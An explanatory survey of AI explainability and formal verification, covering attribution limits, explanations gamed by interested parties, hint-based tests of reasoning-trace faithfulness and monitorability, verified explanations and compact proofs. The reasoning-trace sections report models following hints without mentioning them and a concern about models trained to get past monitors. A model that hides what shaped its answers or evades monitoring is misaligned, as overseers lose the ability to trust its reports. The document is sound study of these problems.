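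Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with many inputs. For any behaviour near the patient and any score, there is a model that has both, because the model can bend elsewhere to make the total come out right. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with this input" and "it falls". Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model has the first. In the worst case over all models,

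specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem assumes that the model can take sufficiently varied shapes, as most neural networks can, and that the baseline includes values away from the patient's. It doesn't apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so the team also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether the scores could predict which way an input moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did better, but on images every method was close to chance.

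To find the right answers for this comparison, the team changed one input at a time, typically to 20 nearby values, and recorded the model's output. They recommend much the same approach to anyone with a specific question about a model. A hospital that wants to know whether a slightly higher oxygen reading would change a ventilator network's advice can enter some higher readings and see whether the advice changes. This answers the hospital's question more directly than a SHAP score does, but it covers only the values tested, whereas a formal proof can cover a whole range. Changing one reading alone may also create a combination of readings that no real patient could have.

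*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two measurements of a patient's oxygen carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a network that relies mostly on one measurement, while the next produces an equally accurate network that relies on the other. A ranking that stays the same for both networks will be unfaithful to at least one of them. Leaving the two measurements unranked avoids this conflict but makes the ranking incomplete. Ventilator data contain many correlated readings, so the order of the top inputs may change when a hospital retrains its network. The paper includes a template for disclosing this instability to regulators.

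### Explanations from an interested party

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone who does not want an accurate explanation could disguise how a model behaves. Using data on 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida, they built a classifier that labelled defendants as high risk if they were African American and as low risk otherwise, and then disguised that rule.

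The disguise works because LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by altering the person's record many times and watching how the output changes. The altered records often look unlike any real person's, and Slack and colleagues trained a second model to recognise them. If a record looked real, their system decided by race; otherwise it used a meaningless feature that the team had added to the data. Both methods therefore mostly measured how the system treated artificial records rather than real defendants.

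LIME ranked the meaningless feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. The version built to deceive LIME always gave the same answer as the openly racist classifier, while the version built to deceive SHAP did so for 91% of defendants. But simply comparing the decisions for black and white defendants would have revealed the bias at once.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Their standard example is a bank explaining to a customer why it refused a loan. To get the explanation it wants, the bank can simply choose a suitable model, explanation method, settings and, for some methods, reference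 data. On a medical dataset, two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions could have quite different SHAP explanations, even for patients on whom they agreed.

With counterfactual explanations, the bank can also choose which answer to give. On a well-known credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that a larger income would have been enough and leave out a counterfactual that involves something more embarrassing. The statement would be true, and the applicant would have little to object to.

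An explanation from an interested party is weaker evidence, even if nobody has lied, because evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be hard to produce if the claim were false. A bank with a hundred explanations to choose from could probably find a respectable one even if its model discriminated, so an assessor learns very little from one. If the assessor fixes the method, settings and reference data in advance, the bank has less room to choose, though it still controls the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with enough access to test an explanation properly would do better to test the decisions themselves.

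They treat medical diagnosis as largely cooperative, and a manufacturer and a hospital do usually both want a ventilator network to work. But their interests can quickly conflict if a patient is harmed and each wants the explanation to show that the other was at fault.

### Do reasoning traces include what influenced the answer?

A reasoning trace could leave out something that affected the answer, although it seems to avoid these problems because the model writes it while working on the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to the question. In one example from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked a model a multiple-choice question about which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly chose "Mississippian". They then asked again, adding that a Stanford professor thought the answer was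 "Hohokam".

If the model switched to the professor's answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, since answers changed for no clear reason only about 1% to 5% of the time. A second language model then judged whether the trace described that influence, and merely repeating the professor's opinion didn't count.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, against 7% for an ordinary model built on the same base. The results varied greatly with the hint. When Chua and Evans marked the suggested answer with a black square, R1's figure fell to 25%. When a model changed its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", almost no trace from any model gave the question as the reason. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and R1 about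 39%.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a faithful trace would require. The answer must depend on the trace's steps, the trace must include every critical cause, and its reasoning should be sound. Tests that use hints mostly expose missing causes, but the other requirements can fail too. A model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next line without mentioning the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have computed something that isn't in the text.

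Some researchers still rely on reasoning traces as accounts of what a model is doing. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on this kind of reasoning, published up to June 2025. It classified 21.7% of them as relying on traces in this way, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete traces as false ones, though any short text must leave out most of what happens in a large network. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed as faithful on other tests. When the models were allowed more computation, the hint appeared in their traces much more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint could affect the answer by changing the reasoning in the trace, in which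 case the written steps helped produce the answer.

A reasoning trace that omits a hint the model used is not necessarily made up, but the omission can still mislead someone who needs to know about the hint. Suppose a model recommends removing a breathing tube because a consultant's note favoured it, but the trace discusses only blood oxygen. Every sentence in the trace may be accurate, yet the doctor would think that the model and the consultant had reached the same opinion independently, when the model had relied on the consultant's.

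### Newer measurements of reasoning traces

How well a person can check an explanation depends largely on which text they can read. Young (2026, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*) collected 10,506 cases in which one of 12 openly available models had followed a misleading hint. Many systems separate the model's working from the answer they show the user, so Young searched both the working and the answer for words connected with the hint.

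| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the working and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the working | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it. The figures for the working are probably too high, because a word like "source" or "evaluation" counted even if the model hadn't written that the hint influenced it.

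The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on how strictly one counts. Young's companion paper *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored 10,276 such cases in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, the scores differed by as much as 30.6 percentage points. Another companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), reports a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the 39% from Anthropic's tests, but this difference does not show that R1 had improved. An assessor can learn almost nothing from a faithfulness percentage unless the developer also says which hints and which scoring rule produced it.

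The prospects are better for tasks that a model can't do without writing. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if following a hint takes a difficult calculation, the model has to work through it in the trace, where a monitor can see it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). They used hard science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. Some hints stated a wrong answer in the text around the question, while others gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it.

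All eleven models followed the simple hints more often than chance, and many did so without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. For complex hints, this gap was 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints quite often, but its traces almost always mentioned them.

A model's tendency to follow hints didn't predict how often it failed to mention them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints the most but was only average at omitting them, while GPT-5.5 was the other way round. The models also differed in which calculations they found hard. Opus 4.8 could do most of the multiplication in the hints without writing anything down, whereas most of the others needed to use the trace. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on monitoring has to establish its value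 separately for each model. Their experiment can't distinguish a model that couldn't decode a complex hint from one that wasn't inclined to use it.

Training can make traces less faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports training a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed the wrong hints too, but rarely mentioned them. Changes to the training reduced these omissions. Dhoot and colleagues found that their models often wrote out calculations they could have done silently. They worry that this useful habit might disappear if developers rewarded models for getting past a monitor.

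Some of the relevant information may exist inside the model before it writes a trace. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Before a model had written any reasoning, their probes predicted whether it would use a hint, and they were as accurate as another language model that had read the whole trace. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. An assessor might therefore want evidence from inside the network, though that evidence needs testing just as much as a trace does.

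### What an assessor could demand

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues complain that researchers often show hand-picked examples, leave out failures and don't compare their methods with simple alternatives. They propose judging every claim about a model's internals on five dimensions. An assessor could turn each dimension into a request.

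| Dimension | Question | What an assessor could request |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of changing the components? | The correlation between the two over varied inputs |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | The share of cases covered, and an analysis of the rest |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat runs with new random seeds, settings and wording |
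| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Results of disabling and isolating them, beside results for random components |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | How much better people predict the model's behaviour with it than without it |

Causal validity is the dimension that a plausible story is most likely to fail. Suppose a developer claims to have found the part of a language model that recognises dangerous requests. The developer replaces the activity of that part with neutral values and measures how much of the model's performance is lost:

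necessity = 1 − (performance with the part replaced) / (original performance)

If a model catches 90% of dangerous requests, but only 18% after the developer replaces the part thought to recognise danger, that part's necessity is 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.8. To measure sufficiency, the developer keeps that part and replaces everything else. If the model then catches 27%, sufficiency is 0.27/0.90 = 0.3. The part matters a great deal but clearly isn't sufficient alone, so an assessor should reject a safety argument that relies on monitoring only that part. The developer should also check whether replacing the part damages unrelated abilities, since such damage would suggest the part does something more general than recognising danger.

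A probe alone would not establish any of this. As the survey points out, a probe can detect information that the model never uses, or something that merely tends to accompany the property of interest. Mirtaheri and Belkin's result is good evidence that a probe can predict hint use, but it doesn't show how the hint changes the answer.

The survey doesn't claim that its measures are the only correct ones. It says that pass marks may be arbitrary, that running every test takes a lot of resources, and that a method may do well on one task and badly on another. An assessor would therefore have to agree with the developer on the model version, the behaviour and the pass marks before seeing any results. Bordt and colleagues' argument suggests that the assessor should also choose at least some of the test inputs, rather than leaving them all to the developer.

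The same approach would work for simpler models. Sedation is the top-ranked input in Jia and colleagues' network. An assessor could ask them to replace several hundred patients' sedation readings with other realistic values, do the same for lower-ranked inputs, and report how often the network's advice changed for each input.

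## How do explanation and formal proof support each other?

Changing the ventilator network's inputs shows only how it responds to the values someone tries. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a property for every input in a stated set, so it can settle whether some kinds of explanation are true. In turn, someone who understands how a network works can sometimes prove things about it with much less work. People can rarely read a computer's proof, so they may also need an explanation of the proof itself.

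### Explanations that a proof can certify

A sufficient reason for an output is a set of inputs that guarantees it. As long as those inputs keep their current values, the output stays the same whatever the others do. Researchers also call this an abductive explanation. Take a model with three yes-or-no inputs:

f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0, so the output is 1. The set {x₁, x₂} is a sufficient reason for that output, because when both stay fixed, the output is 1 whether x₃ is 0 or 1. Neither input can be dropped from the set, because if only x₂ stays fixed, the inputs could become (0, 1, 0), which gives 0, and if only x₁ stays fixed, they could become (1, 0, 0), which also gives 0.

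Unlike most attribution scores, a claim that certain inputs are a sufficient reason for a model's output is either true or false of the model, but it can still mislead. If the model computes x₁ OR x₂ and both inputs are 1, each input is a sufficient reason on its own, and someone who sees only {x₁} might wrongly conclude that x₂ made no difference.

For a ventilator network, a sufficient reason that held over the whole domain would probably have to include nearly every reading, since the free ones could take absurd values, such as a heart rate of zero. Researchers therefore usually let each free input move only a distance ε from its current value. A set S is then a sufficient reason for the output at x if

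class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i

The set of all inputs always qualifies, because fixing every input leaves nothing that can change. In a useful explanation, freeing any one of the fixed inputs would break the guarantee.

### Testing one pixel at a time

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a list of features that may move by up to ε, and tries to prove that the output can't change. It either succeeds, finds an altered input that changes the output, or runs out of time. The simplest way to build an explanation is to run the verifier on one feature after another. For an image, the procedure starts by freeing the first pixel. If the proof succeeds, it leaves that pixel free. If the verifier finds an altered image with a different answer, the procedure fixes the pixel again and adds it to the explanation. It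 then repeats this for each remaining pixel, while the pixels already freed stay free.

A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so this can take 784 proofs, and each one may be hard. The networks in this research mostly consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The verifier first calculates rough limits on each unit's values. If these don't settle the question, it picks a unit whose input could be positive or negative, treats the two cases separately, and repeats this within each case. Twenty undecided units can produce about a million cases, and each further unit can double the number.

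Verifiers therefore need a time limit, and when time runs out on a pixel, the usual method includes it in the explanation, as if it had been shown to matter. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) tested this method on a network with about 230,000 ReLU units. The method took about four hours per digit and gave explanations averaging 452 of the 784 pixels, but it never found an altered image that changed the network's answer. The guarantees held, but every pixel in the explanations was there only because the verifier had not reached a result.

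De Palma and colleagues instead sort the features into three groups. The invariant features are those that the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the model's answer. A feature is counterfactual if letting it vary as well allows the verifier to find an altered input with a different answer, and unknown if the verifier times out. Unknown features remain free to vary in later checks, so the search for altered inputs covers more possibilities.

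In an example with nine features, from a dataset on breast tumours, the usual method returned features 6, 7 and 9, although the verifier had found an altered input only for feature 6. The new method returned features 6, 7, 8 and 9, of which only 7 was unknown. Feature 8 had been invariant under the usual method but became counterfactual because feature 7 could now change at the same time. So a counterfactual feature may be unable to change the answer on its own, and the guarantee covers only changes to the invariant features.

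The team's program, FaVeX, also saves time by testing features in batches, reusing work from one check in the next, and starting each search for an altered image from the previous near miss. On the smallest network this reduced the average time from 183 seconds to 21. The table gives FaVeX's average results for handwritten digits. The explanations are of the usual kind for the two small networks and use the three groups for the two larger ones.

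| ReLU units | ε | Pixels in the explanation, out of 784 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 160 counterfactual, 94 unknown | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 207 counterfactual, 249 unknown | 74 minutes |

The last row averages only three images. An explanation that covers more than half the picture is not much use to a reader, though the counterfactual pixels alone can be more informative. In one example, they trace a recognisable change from one digit towards another. Developers had trained the two larger networks to resist small changes, which makes proofs easier. Even the largest network is tiny compared with a current language model.

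### Proving that one dangerous mistake won't happen

These explanations treat all wrong answers alike. It is bad for a car's network to mistake a stop sign for a no-passing sign, but mistaking it for a 60 km/h sign could kill someone. A method that guards against every wrong answer will mostly describe the mistake the network makes most easily, which may be the less dangerous one. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the user specify which mistake matters.

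Their method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the network's score for "60". It then looks for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all move by up to ε while

lowest possible score for "stop" > highest possible score for "60"

The method searches by repeated halving, so an image of 784 pixels needs about ten proofs. The result is a proof that even if all these pixels change by ε, the network will not prefer "60" to "stop". The network might still prefer a third sign, because the evaluation checked only these two.

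On traffic signs, ViTaX returned 31 features on average and took 47 seconds, while an earlier method called VeriX returned 765 and took nearly 26 minutes. A shorter list means a stronger guarantee for VeriX, which lists the features that have to stay fixed, but a weaker one for ViTaX, which lists the features that are allowed to change. If ViTaX lists 31 features, the proof fails once the next feature in the ranking is also allowed to change. Wang and colleagues present ViTaX's shorter list as an advantage, though they note elsewhere in the paper that ViTaX returns a short or even empty list for a fragile network.

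An imprecise verifier can also shorten the list, so a short list may reflect the verifier as much as the network. On one small digit network, an exact method certified about 130 pixels in 31 seconds, while a faster approximate method certified 111 in 2 seconds. The team also ran ViTaX on networks with up to 694,000 parameters, in about a minute per image. For those networks, the team used a solver from work on probabilistic robustness, so the guarantees may not be absolute.

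Even so, naming the dangerous mistake suits a safety case well, because a hazard analysis already ranks mistakes by their consequences. A developer who can run only a limited number of proofs can use ViTaX to target the worst mistakes.

### Understanding that shortens a proof

A verifier that splits cases works through a network's units without an explanation of what they do together. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried basing proofs on such an explanation. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models, but each extra number in the list would multiply the number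 of inputs by 64.

The team examined the weights to find out how the models do the task. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each item in a list contributes to the output. In these models, it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and the model then copies the number that received the most attention. The order of the list has little effect.

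This knowledge lets a proof skip most of the inputs. If a model with this structure is correct on certain lists of at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the lists that mix them. An even shorter proof groups all the numbers well below the maximum and assumes that the most damaging of them is present.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
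| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat the smaller numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Checking only the simpler lists takes about four million times less computation than running the models on every list. The lower percentages are minimum accuracies, so they do not mean that the models got worse. The gap between 70.2% and 99.92% comes from what the explanation leaves out.

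A wrong explanation can't make a compact proof's guarantee false, because the proof assumes that whatever the explanation doesn't cover behaves as badly as possible. A poor explanation only lowers the guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. An assessor turns the explanation into a program that returns a worst-case bound, then checks how tight the bound is and how much computation it took. A tight bound from a short proof is evidence that the explanation is true, whereas most faithfulness tests can only show that an explanation is false.

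Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies to examine this connection. For each, they estimated how many free numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour completely. Running the model on every input left about a billion, while the short proofs left several thousand. Shorter proofs generally left less unexplained. Among similar short proofs, the guarantee was also tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, though with considerable scatter.

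The main obstacle is that a simplified description of part of a network is always slightly off. When nobody knows how several such errors combine, the proof has to assume the worst case. One version of the short proof, which bounded the leftover errors crudely, guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million for models that are almost always right. The team suspects that larger networks may often have no short explanation of why these errors don't build up.

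### Beyond the toy models

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape. A new explanation of these networks gave tighter bounds on accuracy, from shorter proofs, than previously published explanations did. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the bound was close to the true accuracy. The comparison could therefore help settle a disagreement about how the networks work. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied a type of layer that Gross and colleagues' models lacked. It aims to bound the layer's behaviour from the weights alone, in time proportional to their number, instead of trying every input.

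In all this work somebody had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to avoid this in principle. A crosscoder is a second network that redescribes the first one's activity, across many layers at once, as a combination of features that people may be able to interpret. The proof bounds the error in this description one layer at a time:

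error after this layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error from this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If every layer could double an error, ten layers could turn an error of 0.01 into one of more than 10, even without new errors. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

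Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same unit at once, so the team trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlap. When they kept only the strongest feature at each unit, the penalised crosscoder retained about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Proving things about simpler descriptions like these should be easier, but they do not yet give a useful proof for even a small language model.

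Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, took a more drastic approach and rebuilt part of a model so that its explanation would be true. The model is about the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani replaced or removed components that are awkward to describe in simple arithmetic, and put short, readable programs in place of some of the attention mechanism. The resulting circuit has only three connections. In 67 seconds, a verifier proved four things about it over 1,280 prompts:

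- it always makes the same choice as a simple reference program;
- irrelevant changes to the prompt don't affect the choice;
- each connection matters for at least some prompts;
- small disturbances to the circuit's final internal values never change the choice.

Running the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to show that the circuit agrees with the reference program, but no test could cover all the disturbances, because there are infinitely many of them. The proofs are also about the rebuilt model, which may not work in the same way as the original. On a very similar task with brackets, Somani could match the model exactly only by keeping all 144 of its attention heads, so the result explained little. Rebuilding may well suit a narrow but very important function, but nobody has shown that it would work for a model's general behaviour.

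### Explaining the proof to an auditor

Verification software can output a certificate, which is a record of the result that another program can check. Suppose a bank wants to show that no payment settles before sanctions screening. The certificate might be a set of states that includes every starting state, has no step leading out of it, and contains no state in which an unscreened payment has settled. A program can check these conditions quickly, but a compliance officer reading the certificate would see only a list of state names.

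Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, trained a small network at J.P. Morgan to turn certificates into English. They count an explanation as faithful if it is possible to rebuild the certificate from the explanation alone. To test this, a second network reads only the explanation and writes out a certificate, and an ordinary program compares the facts in the two:

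soundness = facts in both / facts in the rebuilt certificate

completeness = facts in both / facts in the original certificate

If the original contains five facts, and the second network rebuilds four of them and adds nothing, soundness is 4/4 and completeness is 4/5. The headline score would count this explanation as a pass, because it passes every explanation with perfect soundness. The missing fact may not matter in a long path through a process, since an auditor doesn't need every step. It could be serious in the sanctions example, because a set with one state missing may no longer prove anything.

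On 420 test certificates from financial compliance, 90.0% of the explanations passed. With a single setting for generating the text, only 61.7% passed. Trying up to 37 settings and using the checker to help choose among them accounted for the increase. The pass rate fell to 82.4% for phrasings that the team had held back from training. The best pair of general-purpose language models reached 76.1% without any such selection, so the comparison favors the trained network.

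Of the 42 explanations that failed, 33 contained only one wrong fact. The most common error was putting a correct state in the wrong part of the argument, which an auditor would struggle to notice by reading. A bank could run the same check on every explanation and send the failures to a specialist. The check can also be wrong. The second network made mistakes on 3.6% of explanations known to be correct, and it might sometimes guess the right certificate from an ambiguous text.

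Two networks that train together might also develop a private code that means nothing to people. Rodriguez and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the words of each explanation. The pass rate fell from 61.7% to 6.2%, so the second network seems to rely on the sentences. However, a bare list of every state and its role would allow perfect reconstruction and still explain very little. Staff who run the bank's workflows found the explanations clear, but the team did not formally study whether auditors understand them.

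### Choosing what to prove

A proof covers only the property and the inputs that someone specified. Somani writes that "the domain is part of the claim", and records a counterexample from outside the 1,280 prompts. The proofs are also about a circuit that calculates exactly. Real software rounds its numbers, so Somani had to check separately that the two agreed.

For a road sign, the claim also includes ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change. A small ε covers faint noise, but not a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal, or a tilt of the sign, which changes many pixels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ViTaX doesn't help the user choose ε. The user also has to think of a dangerous misclassification before ViTaX can examine it.

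Gross and colleagues' guarantees give equal weight to every list of four numbers. An accuracy of at least 95.3% allows errors on nearly 800,000 lists, and a model could satisfy the theorem but perform badly if those lists came up most often in use. Similarly, a certificate can show that every payment goes through sanctions screening without showing that the screening detects sanctioned parties.

The ventilator network has no complete specification that engineers could prove it meets, but they could still prove narrower properties. For example, they might prove that a worse oxygen reading, with everything else unchanged, never changes the advice from "wait" to "remove the tube". This would rule out one kind of bad advice for every patient in the stated range, which no amount of sampling could do. But the network could still recommend removal a day too early for many patients, since the property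 doesn't cover what happens to them afterwards. The proof would verify that the network meets a requirement, but only evidence from patients could validate the requirement itself.

Explanations can help people find properties worth proving. If a ranking of a network's inputs shows that it gives weight to gender, engineers can require that changing gender alone never changes the network's advice, and a verifier can try to prove this or find an exception. But engineers have to suspect a problem before they can write the requirement, and a ranking that looks sensible gives them no reason to suspect one.

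## Can a system be assured without an explanation?

Engineers could measure how well the ventilator network's advice works on patients without studying how the network produces it. Some philosophers and doctors think that good enough results would justify using a system that nobody can explain. Others think that results alone can't justify it, either because tests miss some faults or because people deserve more than an accurate decision.

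### The case for relying on results

Medicine already relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Treatments based on convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

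In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this kind of history to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), London argued that a less accurate model leaves some diseases undiagnosed and sends other patients for needless tests, so a hospital that chooses one because it is easier to explain is accepting harm to patients. He would still restrict each system to the task its developers had tested it on, and would want trials comparing it with ordinary care.

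*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a more general position, computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, from checks that a result isn't an artefact of how the model was built, from a record of past successes and failures, and from expert judgement. Expert judgement can overrule a good test score. In Buijsman's example, a system that rates criminality from photographs of faces might do well on a test, but experts know that the shape of a face is no evidence of crime.

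Durán and Jongsma also doubt that a second program can make the first one trustworthy. If a doctor can't trust a network without understanding it, the doctor has no better reason to trust a heatmap from software that is equally hard to understand. This is a good objection to unchecked explanations, but an assessor can check some explanations by changing an input and watching the output. Durán and Jongsma also accept that transparency can add to the evidence of reliability.

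Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that the problems people want explanations to solve can each be solved in another way. To detect discrimination, an assessor can compare the model's decisions for different groups, which would have exposed the classifier that Slack and colleagues disguised. When a doctor and a model disagree, Krishnan thinks the doctor only needs to know which facts the model considered. Buijsman finds this less convincing, because lists of important inputs have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments.

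Reliability justifies believing an algorithm's result, but Durán and Jongsma don't think it always justifies acting on that result. Suppose an algorithm warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both trust the warning and put safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) argue that this gap between justified belief and justified action is a reason to remain uneasy about opaque systems.

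### False reassurance about one patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanations are unfit for decisions about individual patients. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung on a chest X-ray, but it doesn't show what the network detected there. A doctor who sees signs of pneumonia there may assume the network detected them too. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study that found such maps too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the resulting false impression "ersatz understanding".

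Ghassemi and colleagues caution against making explanation a condition of clinical use. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* replies that their objection applies mostly to images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, whereas a doctor knows what a glucose reading is and can consider whether it should matter for this patient. That makes the explanation easier to question, but the score it gives a familiar feature can still be wrong, as Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on tabular data showed.

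### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop relying on post-hoc explanations of opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A simple explanation that doesn't match the opaque model in every case is wrong about some of them, and the user may not know which. If it did match in every case, it could replace the model. One of her examples of an interpretable model is a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted rearrest in Broward County about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score.

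Buijsman cites several studies that found no consistent trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, although critics of this approach often assume one. Jia and colleagues' opaque ventilator network, however, outperformed the interpretable models they tried. It seems fair to expect developers to try hard to build a good interpretable model before concluding that they need an opaque one. With scans or free text, they will rarely find an interpretable model that comes close in accuracy.

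Interpretable models also make errors easier to find and fix. In a well-known case, researchers building models to predict which pneumonia patients would die found that asthma appeared to lower the risk. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home people who badly needed care. With an interpretable model, a doctor could notice the odd weight on asthma and correct it.

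London thinks the mistake in this case was using a model for the wrong task. The prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, but nobody had tested whether it could be used to decide who needed that care. Such a test would have exposed the problem, as he says. But a trial in which the model controlled admissions could have put patients with asthma at risk, and reading the model would not have.

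In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity matters when it makes a model less likely to work in new settings or makes it harder for doctors to combine their judgement with the model's output. By that standard, an interpretable model is worth choosing only if it reduces one of these problems, and Grote cautions that the benefits of such models are not yet well understood.

### Fair procedure as well as accurate results

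Suppose two insurers pay the same claims, but only one gives reasons for refusing the rest. A customer refused by the other can't tell whether a clerk entered the wrong date or whether one more document would help. The insurer that gives reasons treats its customers better, even though both have the same error rate.

Buijsman brings together several arguments of this kind. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's ability to present their own case, plan around the rules and correct mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that organisations using AI exercise power over people, and that this power isn't legitimate unless they explain its use. Neither argument depends on explanations making decisions more accurate. Similarly, defendants in court should have a chance to present evidence even if the judge would have reached the right verdict without it.

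An organisation can meet part of this demand without explaining its model, by publishing the system's purpose, its error rates and how people can challenge a decision. This would help a customer object to the system as a whole, but not to the reasoning behind a particular refusal.

Durán and Jongsma are less worried about patients' autonomy. They think the threat comes from software that offers only one treatment, and that a doctor can discuss the risks of several treatments without knowing how the software ranked them. This is a reasonable answer when patients can refuse the recommendation, but a much weaker one for the insurance customer, who has no choice about being refused.

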